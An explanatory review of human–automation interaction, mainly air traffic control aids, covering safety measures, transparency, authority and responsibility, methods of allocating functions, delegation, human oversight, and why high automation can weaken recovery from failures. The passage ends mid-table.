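# Safety, transparency and the division of roles between people and automation

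## The three aims and how each is measured

Human–automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that carry out part of a task for them, as when a pilot monitors an autopilot or a driver hands the steering to software and takes it back. *History and future of human-automation interaction*, by Janssen, Donker and colleagues, reviewed fifty years of papers in one journal and found that researchers increasingly studied settings where time is short or mistakes are dangerous, and users with no professional training.

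Designers of such systems usually want safety, transparency and clear roles. Safety means few accidents. Transparency means the person can follow what the machine is doing. Roles are clear when it is settled who does what and who answers for the result.

### An aid for air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller watches a sector of airspace on a radar screen and tells pilots when to climb, descend or turn. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft on course to break both limits are in conflict, and the controller has to move at least one of them.

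In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested a computer aid for this job with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. In simulated traffic, software handled routine work, such as accepting flights into the sector and passing them on. When it detected a conflict, it advised a new heading for one of the two aircraft. The controller could send the instruction unchanged or alter it first. The advice came with one of three displays. The simplest showed the advised heading as a line. The second added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The third also added a short text, which included the distance the aid aimed to keep between the aircraft.

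Safety requires the aircraft to stay apart even when the aid misses a conflict or advises a bad turn. Transparency requires that the controller can tell why the aid picked this aircraft and this turn, early enough to object. Clear roles require someone to settle beforehand whether the controller or the software decides the turn, and who is responsible if the aircraft come too close.

Advice of this kind was still experimental at the start of 2026. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, reported that the tools in operational use predicted flight paths and identified possible conflicts but did not suggest what to do about them.

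### Automation, its stages and its levels

Automation is a machine or program, including an AI system, carrying out a function that a person did or could do. Some definitions are wider, such as an encyclopaedia entry quoted by Janssen and colleagues, which also includes tasks that would be impossible without machines. The narrower definition suits a discussion of roles better, because there is little to divide when a person could never have done the work. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or takes over from the automation while it runs. In the example, the operator is the controller, not the engineer who wrote the software or the manager who bought it.

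"Automating air traffic control" could mean many things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Any stage can be automated, and the level of automation is how much of that stage the system does, from a little to nearly everything.

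| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar display shows every aircraft | Software dims aircraft that cannot affect the flight in question |
| Analysing information | Software projects each flight path forward | Software flags the pairs that will come too close |
| Choosing an action | Software lists several conflict-free headings | Software advises a single heading |
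| Carrying out the action | Software drafts the instruction and the controller sends it | Software sends the instruction itself |

Levels are easiest to see at the third stage, where a program may offer a menu of options, recommend one, act on its choice unless the operator vetoes it, or act without asking. The planned ARGOS system at the Maastricht control centre would cover much of this range. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, current aids there only detect conflicts. The future system is meant to show the set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out on its own.

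Researchers combine stage and level into a single notion, the degree of automation. The degree rises when the level rises within a stage or when automation extends to a later stage. The scale is ordinal, so it ranks systems without measuring the distance between them. Moving from flagging conflicts to suggesting headings is a step up, and so is moving from suggesting headings to sending them, but nobody can say which step is larger. Some pairs cannot be ranked at all. For example, one program might take over the whole analysis and leave the choice to the controller, while another leaves most of the analysis to the controller but suggests a heading. Neither has the higher degree, because the first automates more of an early stage and the second extends to a later one.

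### Measuring safety

The most direct measure of safety is the accident rate in service, measured per flight, per hour or per kilometre. But accidents are rare, so it takes many hours of operation to show that the rate is low. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which drops below 5 per cent only when λT exceeds about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system has fewer than one accident per million hours, its operators would need about three million hours without an accident, and the design would be old by then.

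So researchers also count milder events that come before accidents. In air traffic control, the obvious one is a loss of separation, when two aircraft break both the horizontal and vertical minimum distances without colliding. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, included it among their measures when they tested an aid for the US Federal Aviation Administration with twelve working controllers. The aid proposed a solution as soon as the controller began to enter an instruction. Controllers resolved potential conflicts quickly with it, and the time and distance that aircraft flew in the sector did not change. Researchers can get counts like these much sooner than accident statistics, but using them to judge safety assumes that whatever reduces the milder events also reduces accidents.

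Measuring distance alone can also make a controller's work look safer than it is. Two aircraft may be legally separated now but stay that way only if the controller turns one of them in the next minute, which a radio failure would prevent. The British training course that Carvell and colleagues adapted for software therefore teaches controllers the fail-safe technique of arranging traffic so that it would stay separated even without further instructions. Instructors watch half-hour simulations and grade safety on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", with written reasons. This lets them mark down bad technique that happened to end well, but the grade depends on their judgment.

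Laboratory studies of automation must also distinguish routine performance, which is how well the operator and the automation do together while the automation works, from performance after a failure, which is how well the operator does once the automation has stopped or gone wrong. To test performance after a failure, the experimenter lets the aid run reliably for a while and then switches it off, has it miss a conflict, or has it give bad advice. The experimenter then measures whether the operator notices, how long that takes, and how well the operator recovers.

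These failures expose different weaknesses. When the aid shuts down, the operator has to take over a task the aid had been doing, and people who have been supervising instead of acting tend to do this less well (the out-of-the-loop problem). When the aid gives wrong advice, the operator has to reject it, and the risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A design can score well in routine use and badly after a failure, so a study that reports only one of the two measures only part of safety. Westin and colleagues varied the style of the advice and the display but had no condition in which the aid failed, so their results are evidence of how controllers respond to working advice, but not of how well they recover from a failure.

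### Situation awareness and workload

Two states of the operator help to explain these scores. The first is situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) defines it as perceiving the elements that matter, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a controller may see two aircraft on the screen, realise that they are converging, and foresee that they will meet in six minutes. Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. The automation is also part of the situation, so a controller who understands the traffic but thinks the aid is still tracking a flight it has dropped has incomplete situation awareness.

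The usual test of awareness is the freeze probe. The experimenter pauses the simulation and asks the operator about the present and future state of the task, such as which aircraft is climbing or which pair will conflict next. The answers can be checked against the record, so they are hard to fake. But the pause interrupts the activity being measured, and real traffic can't be paused. Researchers are therefore interested in inferring awareness from bodily signals while the operator keeps working.

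Workload is the mental effort a task demands. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people to rate it. Westin and colleagues had controllers rate it from 0 to 100 at the end of each run, while Hah and colleagues prompted theirs during the run to press a key on a small pad. They also recorded how long each answer took and how many prompts went unanswered, because a missed prompt can mean the controller was too busy to respond. Other experimenters add a second task and measure how much performance on it drops as the main task gets harder. Hah and colleagues also took physiological measures, using sensors for eye movements, the brain's electrical activity and the oxygen level of its blood. In their simulation, the aid did not change workload.

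Workload and awareness need to be measured separately. Low workload is not good in itself, because an operator with nothing to do may have very little awareness.

### What transparency means

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes two established and nearly opposite senses of transparency. In the "seeing-through" sense, automation is transparent when the operator stops noticing it. For example, someone steering a remote robot through a good, fast link feels present at the site. In the "seeing-into" sense, automation is transparent when the operator can observe what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. From here on, transparency means seeing into, because an operator who has to judge a machine's advice needs to notice the machine. Seeing-through transparency is a good goal for tools that a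 person guides by hand.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud while they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to the flight it was handling. One program, Hawk, had marked an aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots and concluded that Hawk was being too cautious. They had found a fault in its reasoning before anything went wrong. If the display had shown only Hawk's instructions, they would have had to guess the reason for them.

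An explanation is a stated reason for a particular output, such as the text in the fullest display that Westin and colleagues used. Explanations are one of several means of transparency. A diagram of the aid's plan, for example, shows the controller what comes next without stating a reason. The literature uses these terms loosely, and Procter and colleagues, for instance, treat explainability and interpretability as the two components of transparency.

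In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) distinguishes traceability, the capacity to reconstruct afterwards what a system did, from transparency and explainability. A tamper-proof log can help an investigator tell a software fault from a breach of procedure, but it doesn't help an operator who has twenty seconds to decide and cannot read it. The same information may serve both people if it reaches the operator in time. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) designed a program called Mallard that links every instruction to the condition that triggered it and to the larger manoeuvre it belongs to. Both a controller on the day and an investigator months later could consult those links.

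Transparency is hard to measure because it is a property of the automation and its display, while designers care about its effect on a person. Westin and colleagues set the amount of information themselves, then asked controllers to rate on a six-point scale how far they agreed that they could understand why the system had suggested its solution. Such ratings are limited because controllers may think they understand when they don't. A stricter test is to ask operators to predict what the automation will do next, or to check whether they catch its errors. Willingness to take the advice is a poor substitute for either test because, as Westin and colleagues point out, a better view of the aid's reasoning should lower acceptance when the advice is bad.

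### Authority and two kinds of responsibility

The question "Who is in charge?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Authority is the right and the practical ability to decide or act. Role responsibility covers the duties a person is assigned and is answerable for. Causal responsibility is how much a person's own choices influence the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) shows how these can differ when people work with automation.

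In the air traffic example, controllers in the Swedish simulation had more authority than those in the Italian version because they could reject the advice and move the other aircraft instead. A controller whose job is to keep the aircraft in a sector apart has role responsibility for their separation, whatever software is running. A controller who sends every advised heading unaltered has little causal responsibility for where the aircraft go, because a different controller would have produced the same traffic.

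The first two can be read from the procedures, which list the duties, and from the controls, which either include a given button or don't. Causal responsibility has to be estimated, which Douer and Meyer do with information theory. Counting accepted advisories would be misleading. Westin and colleagues designed some of their advice to match each controller's own earlier solutions, and a controller who accepts such advice may have checked it and agreed, or may have accepted it without looking.

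People worry most about operators who have full role responsibility but little of the other two. Douer and Meyer describe operators who have a duty without the authority to fulfil it, and others who have the authority but cannot use it well because the system is opaque. In the second case, poor transparency causes a problem with roles, which a better display might ease, though it would not help operators who lack the authority.

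### When do the aims conflict?

Kent and colleagues see a trade-off between two of the aims in existing software for resolving air traffic conflicts. Programs that optimise perform strongly but are difficult to verify and explain. Programs that follow rules are easy to read but rarely check their plans against uncertainties such as wind. This pattern describes the systems built so far, whereas two aims strictly conflict only if every available design that does better on one does worse on the other. Mallard is an attempt to avoid the trade-off by simulating each manoeuvre under varied conditions before issuing it.

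No experiment can test every available design, but an experimenter can change one feature, hold the rest fixed, and measure all three aims, not only the one the change was meant to serve. This is a way to test whether improving one aim worsens another, and under what conditions. Westin and colleagues did part of this when they presented the same advised heading with three different displays. An experimenter could also vary the degree of automation or the operator's authority to overrule it.

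## How tasks and authority are divided between people and machines

An experimenter varying the operator's authority or the degree of automation has to start from some division of the work. Designers have several methods for dividing it, the oldest of which compares people with machines one task at a time.

### Comparing people with machines

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a list of what people and machines each did better. They judged people better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*,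 Johnson's report for NASA on work done between 2006 and 2010, reproduces the list.

To use the list, a designer breaks a job into functions and gives each one to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. In air traffic control, for example, software would project flight paths and the controller would decide what to do in an unusual emergency.

Fitts and his colleagues were describing the machines of their day, and some entries are out of date. Software now recognises many patterns well and stores far more facts than a person can. A designer could update the entries, but Dekker and Woods (2002) objected to the method itself in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at"). The method assumes that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the job. Dekker and Woods argued that automating a task changes the person's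 remaining work and adds new work, such as setting up the machine and interpreting its behaviour.

Johnson describes a similar result from a 1989 survey by the researcher Earl Wiener, in which more than half of the pilots of highly automated aircraft agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. They moved the controls less but had to reprogram the flight computer, often during arrival and approach, when they were already busy. The survey recorded pilots' opinions rather than measuring their workload, but its results seem inconsistent with the idea of simple substitution.

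Designers who automate whatever a machine can do leave the operator with a miscellaneous set of tasks. These usually include monitoring the automation, which people do poorly. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014) points out that Fitts had recommended the opposite, with machines monitoring people.

### From single tasks to whole jobs

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that included Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh and So-Young Kim looked at the complete set of functions each party ends up with. *Requirements for effective function allocation* sets out five requirements:

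- Each party can perform every function it receives.
- Each party can perform all its functions together, even at the busiest moment.
- The division does not create an unreasonable amount of coordination.
- The division suits the pace of the work and lets people adapt when conditions change.
- Designers choose the division deliberately and early, before they have built technology that is expensive to change.

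Fitts's comparison survives here as a check on the first requirement.

The second requirement is easier to meet when roles are coherent, meaning that a person's functions draw on the same information and serve a recognisable goal. Suppose a controller chose every aircraft's altitude while software chose every heading. The controller would have to follow each turn the software made to pick a safe altitude, so handing half the decisions to software would save much less than half the work.

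The group also looked for mismatches between authority and responsibility. When the automation has the authority to perform a function but the pilot is responsible for the outcome, the pilot has to monitor the automation, and a list of allocated tasks may leave out that work.

Johnson reports how the group turned these concerns into metrics and tried them on a simulated descent into Los Angeles from 31,000 feet. The group compared four ways of dividing the work between a computer model of a pilot and the flight-deck automation, over 360 simulated flights. Some flights were routine. In others, air traffic control cleared the descent late or changed the route, or the aircraft met an unexpected tailwind.

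| Allocation | Pilot's part in managing the flight path | Functions held entirely by one party, out of 21 | Mismatches of authority and responsibility | Pilot actions per flight | Interruptions by automation per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Monitors, while instructions from the ground go straight to the flight computer | 14 | 3 | 543 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | Receives the instructions and programs the computer | 15 | 2 | 544 | 0.22 |
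| Mixed | Manages the descent, while the computer manages the route | 14 | 1 | 902 | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | Sets every target for the autopilot to hold | 16 | 0 | 773 | 1.03 |

No allocation was best on every measure. The mostly manual allocation had the most coherent roles and no mismatches, but the automation interrupted the pilot's checklists and briefings about five times as often as in the two most automated allocations. The mixed allocation required the most actions, because the pilot had to enter targets for the descent and also monitor the computer's handling of the route. On average, it required significantly more actions than the two most automated allocations, but the mostly manual allocation did not.

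In the two more automated allocations, most of the pilot's work was monitoring. When the modellers limited the pilot to three actions at a time, the modelled pilot dropped monitoring first. This result follows from the modellers' decision to give most monitoring a low priority, so it is not evidence of what real pilots do. It would be worrying in a real cockpit, because the pilot's responsibility for the automation depends on monitoring it.

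The mismatch counts also depend on the modellers' assumption that a certified autopilot is responsible for holding heading, speed and rate of descent. If only people can be responsible for a function, all four counts rise by three, but the ranking stays the same.

Designers can use the metrics to identify the drawbacks of each allocation, but not to decide how many interruptions are worth accepting to remove one mismatch. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) advises designers to examine the metrics together, because improving one may worsen another.

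### Designing for interdependence

All these methods begin by splitting the work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, object that many tasks are joint, so the designer's main problem is how the parties will depend on each other while they do them. (The lead author is Matthew Johnson, not the Eric Johnson of the NASA report.)

Dependence between people and machines can be hard, where one party cannot do the job without the other, or soft, where it can but would do better with help. In a system by the roboticist Terrence Fong, for example, a robot that was unsure of its path could ask a person whether the objects ahead were rocks. If no answer came in time, the robot's software made the decision. A scheme that gives each function a single owner has no place for this kind of useful but optional help.

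The designer starts with a table of the steps in the task and the knowledge, skills and resources each step needs. For each step, the designer rates how well each party could perform it and how much every other party could help. For example, the designer might give a middling rating to a robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug, and rate a person who could identify the mug as able to make the step more reliable. The completed table shows where one party must or could support another.

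The designer then works out what the interface needs to make that support possible, using three tests:

- **Observability:** can each party see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task?
- **Predictability:** can each party anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them?
- **Directability:** can each party influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning?

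Johnson's NASA report describes a 1994 accident at Nagoya in which the first officer of an Airbus A300 accidentally switched on a mode that abandons the landing and climbs. The captain pointed this out, but the first officer left the mode on and pushed the controls forward to keep descending, while the autopilot trimmed the aircraft nose-up. The first officer felt the resistance but did not know that the autopilot was causing it, which is a failure of observability. Directability also failed, because pushing on the controls did not disengage the autopilot. The aircraft crashed. Testing for observability and directability can catch this kind of problem, but comparing capabilities would have missed it, since the pilot and the autopilot could each fly the aircraft.

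The method depends on the designer's ratings, so a designer who overrates the automation will miss places where it needs help. But it gives a more precise standard for how transparent automation should be than "as much as possible". Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and ask only for enough to support the relationships the designer has chosen.

### Delegation

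The designer may not need to decide in advance how to divide tasks between people and automation. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman proposed that operators should delegate to automation much as supervisors delegate to staff. They based their approach on a sports team's playbook, in which a short call starts a plan that everyone already knows. Such delegation requires the operator and the automation to share a model of the task, broken down into smaller and smaller parts.

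Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of sending a drone to photograph a target. An operator can order the whole mission and leave the software to choose an aircraft and plan the route. An operator who cares about the route can specify each waypoint instead. The operator also decides which resources the software may use and how much authority it has, on a scale of seven grades:

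| Grade | What the automation may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting |
| Inform | Plan and act, but report what it did |
| Override | Plan and act unless the operator steps in |
| Approval | Plan, but act only once the operator agrees |
| Recommend | Propose a plan, leaving the operator to decide what happens and who does it |
| Monitor | Comment on the operator's own plan |
| None | Nothing |

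The software can have different grades of authority for different parts of a mission. For example, it might need approval to launch an aircraft but have full authority over the flight to the target. Fitts's method assigns each function permanently to either a person or a machine, whereas delegation sets up an agreement that the operator can change during the work.

Miller and Parasuraman also described a three-way trade-off among the competence of the human–machine system, the operator's workload and the automation's unpredictability. A system that copes well with varied situations has to make many decisions, which add to the operator's workload if the operator makes them and make the automation harder to predict if it makes them. Delegation lets the operator choose between higher workload and less predictability from moment to moment, assigning the automation a whole mission when busy and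 specifying waypoints when there is time.

The trade-off applies to a given design, and a better design can improve on it. For instance, a well-rehearsed play may save work without surprising anyone. But deciding what to delegate also takes work, and the operator may have to do it when they have the least time. Miller and Parasuraman supported their proposal with a prototype for planning drone missions, which is evidence that the approach is workable but not that it prevents accidents.

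Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation usually cannot save people any mental effort if they must know everything it is doing and why. The instructions people give when they delegate a task can determine what the automation should report. An operator who set a route needs to know about departures from it, while one who asked only for a photograph may not.

### Can automation and human control both be high?

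*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both. Many scales of automation run from full human control to full computer control, which implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman rejects this implication and argues that designs high on both dimensions are more likely to be reliable, safe and trusted.

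Shneiderman's claim that people can keep a high level of control over highly automated systems depends on what "control" means. If it means making each decision, the claim is false by definition, because handing a decision to the machine gives up control of it. The claim holds if control means setting the goal and the limits, following progress and being able to intervene. A lift passenger chooses the floor and has no say in how the motor runs, yet few passengers feel that the lift is out of their control. In Shneiderman's example of a surgical robot, by contrast, the surgeon still directs the incision, and the automation makes the movement more precise.

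These examples show that a designer can sometimes avoid the trade-off, but Shneiderman also names several cases where either automation or human control has to be limited. Airbags and pacemakers must act before a person could intervene. Safety sometimes requires limiting what a person can do, as with the interlock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he considers combining high automation with high human control to be at the frontier of research.

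People may also be unable to use the control they nominally have. Shneiderman recounts that Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that the manual did not describe and the pilots had not learned to override. The Georgia Tech simulation included a milder version of this problem. In its two most automated allocations, the flight computer limited how steeply the aircraft could descend. The pilot could change the limit, but the modellers assumed that the pilot would not notice it when a late clearance called for a steeper descent. High control in Shneiderman's sense therefore requires transparency as well as a way to override the automation.

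Shneiderman also rejects the idea, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, that computers can be teammates. The two sides differ less in practice, since both want people to be able to direct the machine. Johnson and colleagues also want the machine to be able to influence the person, but warnings and interlocks already do this. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that the debate continues and proposes a middle position, in which AI may act as a collaborator as long as people keep the leading role and final authority.

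### Approving a decision or correcting it

"Final authority" could still mean either that nothing happens until a person agrees or that the machine proceeds unless a person objects. Baum and Laux (2026) build *Constitutive vs. Corrective* around this distinction, developing an idea Laux published in 2024. Human involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default but a person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

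On Miller's ordinal scale, moving from automation that needs a person's approval to automation that a person can only override is just one more step, but it changes what happens when the person does nothing. If an air traffic controller is distracted, an instruction that needs approval is not sent, while one that the controller can only veto is. Neither default is always safer, because an unsent instruction may leave two aircraft in conflict and an automatically sent one may be bad.

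One person can have both roles in the same machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. It also brakes in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct, but the driver may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement. It gives people some control in the cases where Shneiderman finds no time for it, although only over the braking policy and not over a particular stop.

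The classification depends on where one process ends and another begins. Software that needs approval by day and acts alone at night, as the planned ARGOS system might, fits neither definition if it counts as a single process. Treating daytime and nighttime operation as separate processes solves the problem, but then a regulator has to check which one was running.

Requiring a person's approval adds no protection if that person approves everything without looking. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human oversight" for a corrective role whose holder is prepared and able to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. They contrast the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with the AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. A perfunctory approval might be enough to satisfy the wording of the first law,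 and they think the second may protect people better. When the same person must both approve decisions and oversee the system, they recommend adding an independent reviewer elsewhere in the organisation, because someone who is part of a process may find it hard to judge it from outside.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Every method so far is based on the assumption that involving both people and machines is worthwhile. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests this with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

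Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make it worse when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule the AI. Combinations also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

These experiments used AI systems that are now years out of date, so the size of the average loss is a poor guide to how current ones would perform. If the pattern still holds, adding a person would lower performance on more tasks as AI gets stronger. Xu argues that well-designed collaboration can achieve what neither people nor AI could alone. The meta-analysis does not rule this out, since its result is an average and some combinations did outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

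The experiments mostly measured performance on the task. A person may be worth including for other reasons, such as catching a rare failure that a short experiment would not contain, or being accountable for the decision. But a designer who claims that a person improves accuracy needs to compare the combination with both the machine alone and the person alone.

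## Why more automation can weaken recovery from failures

An operator monitoring for rare failures has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and take over. Good automation can make all three harder because it leaves the operator with little to notice or do. People who have been supervising instead of acting then recover from failures less well, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

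### From reliable automation to a failed takeover

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained most of the steps, mainly with examples from industrial plants. The problem starts when automation works well, because an operator who has checked a display for hours without finding a fault has little reason to check it again. Bainbridge concluded from experiments on vigilance that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

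Operators can look away from automation without being careless. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) uses a model of where operators look. The chance of looking at a display rises with how much it stands out, how often the operator expects something to happen there and how much the information matters to the task. It falls with the effort of looking. Operators therefore seldom look at a display that rarely changes and sits at the edge of the workspace, even when its information is valuable. A long run without failures lowers the operator's expectation that anything will go wrong, so under this model reliable automation is likely to get less attention than unreliable automation.

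Operators also lose skill when they stop controlling a process by hand. Bainbridge describes how experienced plant operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. The fine timing this requires deteriorates without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall facts less easily when they rarely use them. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

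The operator also loses situation awareness. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this loss of awareness by giving people an expert system, a program that advises on decisions, for a navigation task. When the program failed, people made decisions more slowly, and the slowing was associated with low situation awareness. They thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone who reads and accepts a recommended route doesn't work through the alternatives as they would when choosing a route themselves.

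Automation may hide a fault until it can no longer compensate for it. For example, a controller that opens a valve further to make up for a leak keeps the readings normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. When the automation fails, the operator takes over a process that is already behaving abnormally. This requires more skill than usual when the operator's practice and awareness are at their lowest, so the response may be too late or wrong. The first failure is the hardest to handle because the operator has no reason to expect it. People usually detect later failures better, so experiments with many failures in one session may make people look better prepared than they would be at work.

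Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response. She pointed out that the most successful systems, which rarely need the operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Testing the trade-off across 18 experiments

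If this mechanism is right, people should cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more of the task. Wickens uses the term "lumberjack effect" (taller trees fall harder) for the overall pattern, in which a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

In *Absence of DOA [degree of automation] Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) base this claim on a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with unaided work as the lowest. This scale could rank every pair of conditions within each experiment.

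They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, such as accuracy or workload, and gave conditions the same rank if they did not differ significantly. To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of conditions. A pair agrees if the more automated condition also has the higher outcome, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Tau is +1 if every pair agrees, −1 if every pair disagrees and 0 if there is no tendency either way. A common version that allows for ties is

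τ = (C − D) / √(P₁P₂)

where C is the number of pairs that agree, D is the number that disagree, and P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of pairs without ties in each ranking. Suppose people perform worst with the lowest of three degrees of automation and equally well with the other two. Two pairs agree and one is tied on performance, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

The overall figure for each outcome is the average of the taus from the experiments that measured it.

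| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Overall tau | Reported p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | .049 |

All four results go in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the strength of the evidence varies. Only one of the 16 experiments found that routine performance fell as automation increased. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured the return to manual control, and five of those clearly pointed to worse performance. Workload ratings fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation to automation in four. The reported p of .056 for workload also seems too low, since the published t statistic (−1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to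 a one-tailed p of about .11.

Tau measures how consistently an outcome changes with the degree of automation, not how large the change is, so a tau of 0.509 does not mean that performance improved by half. An experiment with a small but statistically significant difference counts as much as one with a large difference, and an experiment too small to detect a real difference counts as a tie.

The figure for manual control also covers only failures in which the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. When people followed wrong advice, or missed an event because the automation had not flagged it, the analysts counted the error as a sign of lost situation awareness. The awareness figure therefore combines what people knew with what they did, so it is weaker evidence that lost awareness causes poor recovery.

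### Between analysing information and choosing an action

The meta-analysis suggested that the risk rises most when automation goes from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the overall tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual control after a breakdown. One explanation is that choosing an action makes people think about the state of the system, and they remember what they worked out themselves better than what they were told.

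Only two of the six experiments measured the return to manual control, so the −0.90 is less decisive than it looks. Those two had taus of −0.816 and −1, and researchers who took part in the meta-analysis ran both. The boundary is therefore a plausible hypothesis that needs more independent tests. The meta-analysis also does not support the simple rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because it found no degree below which automation improved routine performance without weakening recovery. It recommended keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over.

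Wickens describes an experiment that crossed this boundary with a simulated robotic arm. Participants moved a payload to a target without hitting a table or entering a hazard zone, and had to judge the arm's position from three camera views. They worked in three ways:

- They steered by hand.
- They steered by hand with an orange line showing the correct path.
- They supervised an autopilot that followed the line.

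After several hours of practice with perfect automation, participants completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into the table and the autopilot followed it. People steering without the line received wrong coordinates too, so they also had an error to catch. The warning that the arm was close to a hazard also failed.

While the guidance was correct, the line improved performance and the autopilot improved it further. When the guidance failed on the seventh trial, people did worst with the autopilot, measured by collisions with the table and entries into the hazard zone. The line gave much of the benefit and did little extra harm to performance when it failed. A computer model based on where people look accurately predicted the size of the performance loss, which supports the idea that reduced monitoring caused it.

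The conditions also differed in what happened if the participant did nothing. The autopilot kept moving towards the table, while a person following the line had to steer the arm there. Some of the extra collisions may therefore come from this default rather than from poorer awareness. The collisions are equally bad either way, but the remedy could be different. For example, requiring a person's approval before each movement would change the default without improving that person's awareness.

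### Can simpler aids be a safe backup?

An experiment published in 2025 gives a reason to doubt that aids are safe if they only direct attention or analyse information, although the robotic-arm result might suggest they are. Its 192 participants managed simulated air traffic with one or both of two aids. The lower-degree aid highlighted conflicts and near misses, and participants resolved the conflicts themselves. The higher-degree aid resolved conflicts on its own. The automation failed once. The table shows how often participants missed the failure, compared with when they had only the higher-degree aid and it failed.

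| Aids provided | What failed | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Higher-degree aid only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both aids | 15 percentage points more |
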